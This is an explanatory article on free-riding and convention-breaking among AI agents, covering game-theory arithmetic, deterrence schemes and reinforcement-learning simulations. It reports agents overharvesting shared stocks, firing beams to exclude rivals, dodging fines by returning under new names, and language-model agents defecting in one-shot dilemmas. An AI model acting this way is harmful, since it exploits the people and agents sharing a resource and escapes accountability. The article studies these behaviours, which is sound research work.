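# Free-riding and convention violation by AI agents

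## What free-riding and breaking a convention mean

Free-riding means benefiting from what others contribute or conserve while contributing less than one's share or taking more. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each member of a group prefers to follow as long as the others follow it, such as driving on the right. Economists, philosophers and political scientists developed both ideas to describe people. Researchers now apply them to AI agents, programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, because several agents often share a resource such as a queue for computing jobs, a code repository or a website's servers. An agent that fills the job queue with its own work free-rides on the agents that limit how much they submit. If an agent saves its files under names no other agent expects, it breaks a convention, though it probably gains nothing by doing so.

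According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, members of a group have an incentive to free-ride when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others do, each loses more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on anyone else's. Contributing can mean giving something up to produce a good that would not otherwise exist, as taxpayers do for street lighting, or refraining from something that does damage when everyone does it, such as polluting a river. In both cases the group may face a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate.

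### Contributing too little

The standard model here is the public goods game. Each of N players starts a round with e tokens and pays some of them, c, into a common pot. The pot grows by a multiplier α, and the players split it equally, whoever paid in. Player i ends the round with the tokens it kept plus an equal share of the multiplied pot:

payoff of i = (e − cᵢ) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N

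The multiplier lies between 1 and N. If it were below 1, contributing would waste tokens. If it were above N, each contributed token would return more than one token to the contributor, so there would be no dilemma.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a version of this game with seven AI agents, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven share one pot, each token contributed becomes 1.6 tokens, which are split equally, so every player, including the contributor, receives about 0.23. The contributor loses about 0.77 tokens, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. The table applies this calculation to agents that contribute either all their tokens or none.

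| Free-riders among the seven | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | – | 224 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 47.4 | 212 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 38.3 | 188 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 24.6 | 152 |
| 7 | – | 20 | 140 |

A lone free-rider ends with 47.4 tokens where paying in would have left it with 32. Whatever the other six do, switching from full payment to none gains an agent 15.4 tokens: the 20 it keeps, less the 4.6 that would have come back to it from the pot. Once three agents free-ride, the four contributors are worse off than if nobody had paid anything. (The paper's own totals are 52 for full cooperation and 40 for none, because they include a further 20 tokens that agents could spend on rewarding or punishing each other.)

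Agents can also pay part of what they have, so an experimenter has to decide where free-riding starts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as a free-rider if it paid 5 tokens or fewer, a quarter of its endowment, and as a high contributor if it paid 15 or more. When the rest pay 20, an agent that pays 5 earns 43.6 and counts as a free-rider, while one that pays 6 earns 42.8 and does not. The cut-off is useful for counting, but both agents are free-riding if the standard is an equal share.

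### Taking too much

A common-pool resource is a stock that anyone in a group can use and that runs down if they overuse it. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, simulated one for AI agents, a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double in quantity, up to that limit. If five agents each take 10 tons a month from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so the agents can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely.

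Suppose one agent takes 20 tons every month while the other four keep to 10, so the group catches 60 tons a month. The first month's catch leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month, the agents try to catch 60 tons when only 40 remain, and they exhaust the stock.

Even if an agent takes only 11 tons a month, one more than its share, the lake is empty in the sixth month unless another agent adjusts. Each month's shortfall below 100 tons is twice the sum of the previous shortfall and the excess catch, so the shortfall grows from 2 tons to 6, 14, 30 and then 62.

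The overuser catches more than its neighbours. If the five split the last 40 tons in proportion to what each wanted, the agent that takes 20 tons a month catches 53.3 tons in all, and the others catch 26.7 each. But if everyone had shown restraint, the overuser would have caught 60 tons by the sixth month and 120 over the simulation's full twelve months. Overfishing on this scale benefits an agent only if it expects the fishing to stop within five months or cares about doing better than the others.

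The sustainable share also changes with the stock. Piatti and colleagues define a sustainability threshold, the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. In this lake the threshold is half the stock, which is 10 tons per agent when there are 100 tons and 8 when there are 80. So by the second month of the example, the four agents still taking 10 tons are overfishing too, although 10 tons was a sustainable share the month before.

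If all five had taken 20 tons in the first month, they would have emptied the lake, but nobody would have free-ridden, because nobody would have held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that the tragedy of the commons, in which unrestricted use exhausts a resource open to all, is a free-rider problem that can occur without any free-riders. A collapsed stock alone is therefore poor evidence that some agent exploited the rest.

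### Conventions, social norms and written rules

Most philosophical work on convention starts from David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*, whose account is still arguably the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers general conformity given that nearly all conform. Some alternative would also have worked if the group had settled on it instead.

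Driving on a particular side of the road is a good example of a convention. Suppose two drivers approaching each other each get a payoff of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. If one driver switches sides alone, both drivers' payoffs fall from 1 to 0, so switching is a bad idea even if nobody punishes it.

Someone who would prefer a different convention may have a motive to break the current one at a loss, in the hope of replacing it. Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives the case of two people who want to spend the day together, but one would rather play golf and the other would rather go to the opera. Doing either activity together is worth 2 to the person who prefers it and 1 to the other, and going separately is worth nothing to either. If they have settled on golf, the opera lover loses 1 by going to the opera alone, but would gain 1 if the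 other person switched too.

Queueing is different because someone who jumps the queue gets served sooner while the people behind wait longer, so queue-jumpers benefit as long as nobody reacts. This has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player social dilemma. In Bicchieri's version, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A social norm is a shared expectation, backed by disapproval or punishment, that keeps people from defecting to get the 4. On Bicchieri's account, followers of a norm prefer to comply on condition that they believe both that enough others comply and that enough others think they ought to. Some also need the prospect of a sanction, which is a penalty for breaking the norm or a reward for keeping it. To follow a convention, people need only believe that others comply, because complying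 is then in their own interest.

People seem to treat queues as more than a way of saving time. In *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) gave queue-jumping scenarios to fans waiting overnight for places near the stage. They found that intrusions upset fans even when the intruder came in behind them and did not affect their place. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018) describes unwritten rules, with exceptions, that keep queues orderly without state enforcement.

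The boundary between conventions and norms is blurred in practice. A stock trader who invents new hand signals loses only their own deals, but a driver on the wrong side of the road may kill someone, and other people will blame the driver for it. Bicchieri expects conventions to turn into norms where breaking them harms others. Lewis held that conventions tend to become norms anyway, because each person can see that the others want them to conform. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency does not make disapproval part of what a convention is. A workable test for AI agents is to remove all losses from punishment from their payoffs, including the punisher's losses, and check whether an agent that alone breaks the pattern still does worse. If it does, the pattern is a convention.

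*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster et al., 2021) distinguishes norms that stabilise cooperation by penalising defection from norms that select one of several workable arrangements. One norm can do both, since a group with several ways to cooperate may need its members to contribute and to do so in the same way.

Breaking a written rule is different from both free-riding and breaking a convention. Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* sorts statements about conduct into shared strategies, norms and rules. "Each boat takes 10 tons" is a strategy, "Each boat must take no more than 10 tons" is a norm, and adding "or lose its licence" makes it a rule. *Laws, Norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* distinguishes formal rules that match the rules people actually work by, formal rules that match them only with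 the help of social norms, and formal rules with no evident relation to them. If a posted quota allows each boat 10 tons a month but every boat takes 12, a newcomer that takes 12 breaks the rule but follows the practice. If the quota is 12 tons, all five boats can obey it, catch 60 tons a month between them, and empty the lake in the third month, so complying with a written limit does not show that an agent is taking a sustainable share.

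### Two kinds of AI agent

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error, over many rounds, which actions bring it more reward. Vinitsky and colleagues use the usual formal setting, a Markov game. At each step, each agent observes part of the state of the world, and all the agents act. Their joint actions and chance determine the next state, and each agent receives its own numerical reward. Such an agent can learn a convention without having it described. If the other cars keep right, keeping left brings collisions and low reward, so the agent comes to keep right. It can learn to overfish by the same process. Saying that the agent "prefers" an action means only that the action has a higher expected reward. This is close enough to Bicchieri's usage, in which preferences and beliefs can be unconscious dispositions. An experimenter can look for such dispositions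 by changing what the other agents do and recording whether this agent's behaviour changes too.

A language-model agent is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that is given a goal and chooses actions, often through software tools such as a web browser. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, each agent received a text with the rules, its own last five rounds and anonymised records of what the others had done, and replied with a decision and a reason for it. The agents of Piatti and colleagues could also talk to one another after each month's catch. Such an agent is not retrained between rounds, so it learns about the group's habits from the text it is given. Its self-interest is harder to define than that of a reinforcement-learning agent, because the tokens are a score that the experimenters keep, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues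 deliberately left any goal out of their instructions. Calling a language-model agent a free-rider therefore describes only what it contributed and received, and any claim about why it did so needs separate evidence.

### Hard cases

Some agents break a convention because they never learned it. Bicchieri counts people as followers of a rule only if they know that it exists and applies, and attributes most lapses from a convention to misreading the situation or poor learning, as when a visitor to England drives on the right. There is no share to measure in this case. The visitor breaks the convention by driving differently from everyone else, without defying anyone.

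An agent can free-ride on others' restraint without knowing about it, because it can still take more than its share. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to a fishery that four agents had been running for months, without showing it what had happened before. With five agents, the equal share of a full lake's sustainable catch is 10 tons, so a newcomer that takes 20 is free-riding whether it knows this or not. Its ignorance affects how much it is to blame and what the remedy should be, which may be as simple as telling it. The newcomer's arrival also reduces the original agents' share from 12.5 tons to 10, so one that keeps taking 12 now takes too much. The experimenters also told the newcomer to maximise its own profit and to be indifferent to the others' welfare, so its behaviour cannot show the effect of ignorance alone.

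An agent's instructions may forbid it to comply, as when an operator orders it to keep every token in the public goods game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) limits norms to actions over which people have control, and the agent does not control its orders. But its fair share is still 20 tokens, like everyone else's, and it still ends up with 47.4. Free-riding has taken place, and the operator is responsible for it. If the group instead accepts the ban as a good reason not to contribute, for instance because the agent's contribution would have been confidential data, then the agent's fair share is zero and it is not free-riding. The exemption still leaves the other six with 27.4 tokens each instead of 32.

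In the last case, an agent takes more because it needs more, which people often accept. The psychologist Nick Haslam writes in Pursuit's *Now we know* that patients with a cut hand do not mind when someone with a broken leg goes ahead of them. People accept this less readily where need is easy to invent. *Cutting in Line* notes that bank customers who push in usually plead urgency, and that people in other queues aggressively refuse to allow pushing in. An agent's share in such cases is whatever the group's norm allots to its degree of need. In the fishery, an agent with a recognised claim to 20 tons takes its share, provided the other four reduce their catches to 7.5 tons each, which keeps the total at 50. If they stay at 10, the lake is empty in the third month, even if the claim is good. An observer who has only the catch records, with one agent landing 20 tons and the rest landing 7.5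 each, cannot tell a needy agent from a greedy one whose neighbours are making up for it.

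## What theory says about deterring free-riders and keeping conventions

An observer who cannot tell a needy agent from a greedy one will sometimes punish the wrong agent. Any theory of deterrence has to allow for these errors, because they affect how large a penalty must be and how much it harms agents that behave well.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a monitor checks every agent after each round of the public goods game. It flags a free-rider with probability p and, by mistake, a contributor with probability q. Each flagged agent pays a fine F. Free-riding then costs an agent pF on average, while contributing costs it qF. If free-riding brings a gain of g before any fines, an agent that maximises its average payoff contributes when

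(p − q) × F > g

In the game with seven agents, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, g is 15.4 tokens. If a monitor flags 90% of free-riders and 10% of contributors (p = 0.9, q = 0.1), the fine must exceed 15.4 / 0.8, or 19.3 tokens. A high detection rate helps little if false alarms are nearly as common. If the same monitor flagged 80% of contributors, the fine would have to exceed 154 tokens, over three times what a lone free-rider has at the end of the round.

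False alarms also reduce what the group gains by cooperating. When all seven contribute, each ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20, a gain of 12. With a fine of 19.3 and q = 0.1, each contributor loses an average of 1.9 tokens to mistaken fines. At the smallest fine that deters, this loss equals q × g / (p − q), which grows quickly as q approaches p. With p = 0.9, the loss exceeds 12 tokens once q is above about 0.39. Above that rate, the agents would do better with no contributions and no fines, unless the fines are returned to the group.

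A single cut-off also fails to deter agents from contributing just above it. With a cut-off of 5 tokens, like the one Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, an agent can contribute 6, avoid the fine and still end up 10.8 tokens better off than if it had contributed 20. A fine that rises with the shortfall would remove that advantage, but the monitor would then have to measure how much each agent contributes, instead of only whether it is above the cut-off.

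### Threatening to stop cooperating

A group with nobody to collect fines can threaten to stop cooperating. In the harshest version, which game theorists call grim trigger, all seven agents contribute everything until one of them fails to, and after that nobody ever contributes again. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to next round's tokens relative to this round's. A free-rider gains 15.4 tokens now and loses 12 in every later round, a loss worth 12 × δ / (1 − δ) today. Cooperation therefore holds when

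12 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 15.4, which means δ ≥ 15.4 / 27.4, or about 0.56

The weight can also stand for the probability that there will be another round. A value of 0.56 then corresponds to a game that lasts 2.3 rounds on average. The agents must not know which round is the last, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval*, which covers repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts with one theorem. Agents that knew would free-ride in the last round, because they would have no future cooperation to lose. That would remove the reason to contribute in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

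*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the general form of this condition and notes that group size need not make it harder to meet if everyone sees everything. In the token game, with the same endowment and multiplier, the threshold never rises above 0.625 however many agents join, but large groups have more trouble with observation.

Suppose all the agents see the monitor's flags and a single flag ends cooperation for good. With q = 0.1, the chance that the monitor wrongly flags at least one of seven contributors is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, so cooperation lasts about two rounds. The agents have so little future cooperation to lose that they would free-ride at any value of δ. With the same monitor, a fine of just over 19.3 tokens would deter them. If q falls to 0.01 while p stays at 0.9, the threat of ending cooperation deters free-riding again for δ above 0.63, but a false alarm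 still ends cooperation after about 15 rounds on average.

Shorter punishments reduce this loss, and so does punishing only the agent that the monitor flagged. Wolitzky reports that if observation is noisy and every punishment falls on all members alike, the weight agents place on the future has to approach 1 almost exponentially fast as the group grows. Punishing individuals requires much less patience, but it also requires information about individuals. Checking a random sample of agents each round can be enough if the agents are patient. A single figure for the whole group, such as the number of fish left in a lake, is much less useful, because each agent's effect on it shrinks relative to the noise as more agents fish.

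### Who bears the cost of punishing

Aimed punishment needs an agent to carry it out. Suppose one of the seven agents free-rides, and punishing it would make it contribute in the next round. Its 20 tokens would then add 4.6 to the payoff of each of the other six, or 27.4 in all. If punishing costs 10 tokens, the six gain as a group when one of them punishes, but the punisher loses 5.4, so each would rather another did it. This is second-order free-riding, and even an agent that always contributes its full share to the pot can do it.

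The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), describes the same difficulty with making and enforcing rules. Everyone in a group benefits from workable rules, including those who did nothing to write them, and everyone benefits when someone else enforces them. If self-interest stops people from sharing a fishery sensibly, it should also stop them from setting up the rules and monitoring that would solve the problem. Yet Ostrom found many groups that had set up both rules and monitoring.

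**Punishing those who do not punish.** In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed metanorms, norms that require agents to punish anyone who lets an offence pass. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, describe and rerun Axelrod's simulations. In the basic norms game, each of 20 agents gets chances to defect. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Before deciding, the agent knows the probability S that any given other agent will see it defect. S changes from one opportunity to the next. A witness can punish the defector, in which case the witness loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. Agents differ in boldness, which is how high S can be before they stop defecting, and in vengefulness, which is the probability that they punish a defection they see. Every four rounds, high scorers leave more copies of themselves and low scorers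 leave none, with occasional random changes. Vengeful agents lose points by punishing while the rest share the benefit, so vengefulness dies out, boldness rises and the norm collapses.

In the metanorms game, agents can also punish a witness they see failing to punish a defection. The witness loses 9 points, and the punisher again loses 2. In Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations, the agents established the norm every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran the model 1,000 times for up to a million generations and found that the norm usually collapsed in the long run. Once defections almost stop, vengefulness makes no difference to anyone's score, so it drifts at random. When an agent eventually defects again, too few others may be willing to punish it.

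The rare defections are also the least likely to be seen. Even if every agent punishes whatever it sees, a witness that stays silent has probability S of losing 9 points to each of 18 others, an average loss of 162S. A witness that punishes loses 2 points, so staying silent loses fewer points on average whenever S is below about 1.2%.

Galan and Izquierdo also found that the result depends heavily on the payoffs. When they divided the penalty for silence and the cost of imposing it by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider those values more realistic, since people who grumble at a latecomer seldom grumble as much at colleagues who said nothing. When they raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs, because more frequent defections gave the agents more chances to catch silent witnesses.

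A later replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results. It also found that the norm did not require agents to have a single propensity for punishing both offenders and those who let offenders go unpunished. Galan and Izquierdo had thought the norm unlikely to last without that link. On this evidence, metanorms can keep a norm from collapsing for a long time under some payoffs, but a group that relies on them needs a way to keep its members punishing when offences are rare.

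**Punishment by the whole community.** Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) describes a scheme in which agents punish by defecting. Defecting is already the better move in a single round, so they give up little by punishing. In the simplest version, agents meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma and never learn who their partner is. Each cooperates until a partner defects against it, then defects against everyone. One defection therefore spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the agent that started it. The number of defectors grows exponentially at first, so according to Wolitzky, the patience agents need for the scheme to work rises only slowly with group size.

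One mistake could set off the same spread. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that a modified scheme survives small amounts of noise and stays nearly efficient. A public random signal can achieve this by restarting cooperation from time to time.

Agents that always defect do more damage. Wolitzky describes a proof that if each agent has even a small fixed chance of being this type, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous group fall close to what they would be if everyone defected, however patient the other agents are. One more constant defector barely changes what happens in the group, so an ordinary agent can act like one without making its own future noticeably worse. Recognising partners helps little unless the same pairs meet often, and in a group of 1,000, a given pair meets on average once every 999 rounds.

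Theorists respond by giving agents more information. Kandori also proved that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community updates systematically. Wolitzky reports that gossip can have the same effect, as when partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they play. Labels have to record how an agent's partner had behaved, because otherwise an agent that defected to punish a free-rider looks the same as a free-rider. Labels also depend on honest reports. eBay sellers used to answer bad ratings from buyers with bad ratings of their own, which is probably why the site stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings in 2008.

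**Monitors and small first penalties.** Ostrom worked from cases. She compared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that users had managed successfully for generations with others that had failed, and could not find any specific rules that the successful ones shared. In 1990 she proposed eight more general principles instead:

1. The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries.
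2. What users take is in proportion to what they put in, under rules that suit local conditions.
3. Most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is and start small.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise.
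8. In large systems, small units sit inside larger ones.

The fourth principle deals with second-order free-riding by making monitoring somebody's job. In some communities everyone takes a turn as monitor, and in others all users pay into a fund for the monitors' wages. Ostrom cites a study of 130 forests in a dozen countries. It found that local people with recognised harvesting rights were more likely to monitor one another, and that forests were in better condition where they did.

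The fifth principle puzzled Ostrom, who had spent 15 years studying the police and knew the argument that penalties must outweigh the gain from crime. In many of the successful systems, the first penalty was far too small to do so. She explains that offenders learn from it that somebody noticed, and everybody else is reassured that cheats get caught. A small penalty also allows for honest mistakes, and it may be enough for people who are willing to cooperate as long as others do.

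A calculating agent would accept a small first penalty if it gained more by free-riding. Suppose the fines in the token game are 2 tokens for a first flag, 10 for a second and 40 for every later one. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, free-riding gains an agent 15.4 tokens and raises its expected fine by 1.6 tokens if it has no flags, 8 if it has one and 32 if it has two or more. An agent that looks only at the current round will therefore free-ride until the monitor has flagged it twice. Honest agents also reach the 40-token fine, but more slowly. They get their second false alarm after 20 rounds on average, so the group has to let old flags expire.

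Critics objected that the principles leave out conditions such as small groups, similar members and active leaders. Ostrom answered that those conditions help explain whether users organise at all, while the principles concern why some arrangements last. Of 33 studies that her student Michael Cox had coded, 24 supported the principles moderately or strongly and one strongly contradicted them. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) extended the count to 91 studies and found the principles well supported, though it reworded some of them. These studies are much better evidence about human communities than a simulation is, but they do not isolate the effect of any one principle, and the people in these communities usually expected to live alongside one another for years.

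### Conventions as equilibria

Conventions in Lewis's sense are equilibria of coordination games, so no agent gains by being the only one to depart from them. This explains why a convention persists without fines or threats, but not why a group has one convention rather than another, because such games have several equilibria.

Suppose ten agents exchange files in either an old format or a new one. When two agents meet, each gets 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and nothing if their formats differ. Each round, every agent picks the format that would have earned more in the previous round, given the mix of formats the group used. If a share x of the group used the new format, using it earns 2x on average and using the old one earns 1 − x, so agents switch to the new format once x exceeds one third. Four agents using the new format are therefore enough to make the whole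 group adopt it, while seven would have to use the old format to bring it back.

Now suppose each agent independently picks the wrong format by mistake 5% of the time. While the group uses the old format, four or more agents make a mistake in the same round about once in 1,000 rounds. While it uses the new one, seven or more do so about once in 12 million rounds. The group will therefore spend almost all its time using the new format, whichever it began with. The economist Peyton Young and others developed this approach in the 1990s. In games with two conventions, as mistakes become rarer, the group spends a larger share of its time on the convention that takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave.

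The group may not end up with the better convention. Suppose an agent that uses the new format with a partner on the old one corrupts its own files and loses 3. The new format is still worth twice as much when everyone uses it, but agents will now adopt it only if more than two thirds of the group already have. It takes seven mistakes to leave the old format and only four to leave the new one, so the group ends up with the old format nearly all the time.

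A committed minority, a subgroup that always follows its own alternative convention, acts like mistakes that never go away. In the original version of the example, four committed users of the new format convert the group at once. Three need one mistake among the other seven agents, which happens about every three rounds. Two need two mistakes among the other eight, which takes about 17 rounds on average. The critical size of a minority therefore depends on how much time it has to convert the group.

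Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, found something similar without random mistakes. In their simulation, ordinary agents copy whichever behaviour has been more common among their neighbours, while committed agents move by swapping places with ordinary ones. In many of the simulated networks, the committed agents eventually converted everyone, although the usual estimates put the tipping point at 20–30% of a population. Committed agents never change their behaviour, and once everyone has joined them, there is nobody left to copy the old behaviour from. How often the committed agents moved had the largest effect on how long the change took.

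### Where AI agents depart from the assumptions

All these forms of deterrence assume that a penalty follows the agent that earned it, but an AI agent may be able to return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem for people on the internet. In one case, a woman expelled from a health support group for inventing an illness joined others with new stories. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random, can see the full record attached to a partner's name, and can change their own name for free. If names were fixed, players could deter cheating by defecting against anyone who cheated in the previous round. Because a cheat can return as a newcomer, players have to treat newcomers with suspicion.

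Newcomers can earn trust by "paying their dues", which means cooperating for a while with established players who may defect against them. In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", Friedman and Resnick proved that once there are occasional mistakes or a few malicious players, no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation in a large group. The social cost in the title is that honest newcomers must also accept this treatment.

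The deterrence inequality shows how large the dues must be. An agent will never pay a fine larger than the cost of taking a new name, so in the token game a new name must cost at least 19.3 tokens for a fine of that size to work. Keeping newcomers out of the pot for two rounds would be enough, since they lose 12 tokens for each round they miss. Graduated penalties are especially easy to evade, because an agent that changes its name after each flag only ever pays the 2-token fine.

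Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees, but these shut out people who cannot afford them. They preferred a certificate that gives each person one permanent name per community without revealing who the person is. Certifying each AI agent would achieve little if its operator could start another at will, so the limit of one name would have to apply to operators.

Most of the calculations above also assume that agents choose and err independently. Copies of one language model have the same training and may respond to the same situation in the same way. Different instructions and randomness in their outputs will weaken the resemblance, so how alike they are has to be measured case by case. The extreme case of perfect copies shows what is at stake:

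- **Contributing.** An operator that runs k identical agents out of seven, and wants the highest total for them, gets back 1.6 × k / 7 tokens for each one they contribute. With five or more copies this exceeds 1, so contributing pays even for a selfish operator.
- **Monitoring.** If six monitors each catch a free-rider half the time, independently, at least one of them catches it 98% of the time. Six identical monitors all miss the same cases, and the figure stays at 50%.
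- **Keeping a convention.** Ten identical agents that make a mistake 5% of the time all make it together. They would abandon either file format about every 20 rounds, and it would no longer matter that one convention takes four mistakes to leave and the other seven.

Similarity among agents can therefore make free-riding less attractive but harder to detect. It can also let a single model update create a committed minority.

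The remaining assumption, that agents maximise their payoffs, describes people rather poorly. Ostrom notes that people give 40–60% of the optimal amount on average in one-shot public goods experiments, where theory predicts they will give nothing. Recent language models look closer to the theory. The six that Tewolde and colleagues tested always defected in one-shot dilemmas, and for most of their decisions they wrote that their own payoff was at least part of the reason. Such written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what produced a choice.

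An agent whose operator has told it to keep every token, whatever happens, behaves like the permanent defectors in Wolitzky's account. No fine in tokens will change its choice. The group can exclude it or fine the operator, who can change the instructions.

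## Simulations with reinforcement-learning agents

Game theory treats contributing, free-riding and punishing as single moves that every agent already knows how to make. A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn the skills these moves require, such as walking to an apple, aiming at a rival or cleaning a river, and some take longer to learn than others. Since 2017, researchers have studied such agents in small video games, where the agents learn these skills while also learning whether cooperation increases their reward.

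### What self-interested learners do to a shared stock

For *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two games. In Gathering, both agents collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits take the other agent out of the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but it leaves more apples for the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two agents chase a prey, and each earns more if both are close by when one catches it.

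To find out what kind of dilemma these games posed, the researchers had agents that had learned to cooperate play against agents that had not, and averaged their scores. Both games could produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The extra capacity helped agents learn the harder skill in each game, which was hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack.

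Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also defected more in both games, although patience supports cooperation in the theory of repeated games. In Gathering, an agent must spend time aiming at a rival before it benefits from shooting, so a patient agent is more likely to learn to shoot.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studied larger groups, typically of twelve, sharing a stock that can run out. Later papers call this type of game Harvest. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four apples lie within two squares of it, 5% if there are three or four, 1% if there are one or two, and zero if there are none. As a patch thins out, the average wait for an apple to grow in an empty spot therefore rises from 10 steps to 100. A patch that agents have stripped stays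 bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

The researchers tracked four measures of how the group was doing:

- **Efficiency** is the average reward per agent.
- **Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their apples. Agents that collect steadily throughout score about 500, while agents that collect at a steady rate and exhaust the field by step 500 score about 250.
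- **Peace** is the average number of agents that are not serving a time-out after a hit from the beam.

A single agent learned to harvest sustainably, but a group at first did not. Early in training, the agents moved at random and picked whatever apples they came across, which left the stock healthy. Then they got better at finding apples. After about 900 episodes the harvest fell sharply, and at its lowest point the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its starting level.

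The apples recovered because agents learned to fire at one another, not because they learned restraint. They fired at first only when apples were scarce, and later even when there were still plenty. Each hit removed the target for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents' harvesting remained much less sustainable. A healthy stock is therefore poor evidence that agents are cooperating. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses the same kind of game, still describes the result as sustainability through the exclusion of competitors.

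Exclusion also led to unequal harvests. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one agent in twelve, that agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the others depleted the rest of the map. When every agent had the beam, inequality rose on maps whose walls made a territory easy to defend. Late in training, an agent that used the beam collected more than one that did not, however many others used it, so self-interest led all of them to use it. The group would have collected the most if seven agents had not used the beam.

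### Rewards that depend on what others earn

If self-interested learners overharvest, a designer can change what they are trying to maximise. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike earning more. The researchers loosely call these two dislikes envy and guilt. At every step, agent i learns from this adjusted reward instead of from its own points, rᵢ:

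rᵢ − α / (N − 1) × (sum of the others' leads over i) − β / (N − 1) × (sum of i's leads over the others)

A lead is the difference between two agents' running totals of recent rewards, in which older rewards count for less. The constant α sets the strength of envy, and β sets the strength of guilt. Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 10 and the other four have 4 each. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that worked best, a guilty leader loses 0.3 points per step and an envious follower loses 7.5. In these games the beam takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, so one hit erases the lead and the loss it causes the follower.

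Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in a version of Harvest and in a new game, Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only while agents keep down the waste in a river some distance from the orchard. Agents get no reward for cleaning, and each game starts with so much waste that no apples can grow. Unlike in Harvest, where agents free-ride by taking too much, an agent in Cleanup free-rides by contributing too little, staying in the orchard while others clean.

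In Cleanup, groups of guilty agents settled into having two of the five regularly clean large amounts of waste, and they earned far more than plain learners. A guilty agent soon discovers that cleaning gives the others more apples and so reduces its lead. Envy did not help in Cleanup, since fining an agent for eating does not teach it how to clean. In Harvest, one envious agent among five could preserve the stock by fining overusers as they took too much, while guilt helped only slightly. The benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal. This suggests that the signal works by attaching an immediate loss to behaviour whose harm comes much later.

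Both remedies had drawbacks. Fines cancelled out a large part of what the envious agents gained by harvesting sustainably. Guilt caused no such losses, but it worked only if most of the group had it, because other agents could exploit the guilty ones. In a separate two-player game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, even though this gained them no apples.

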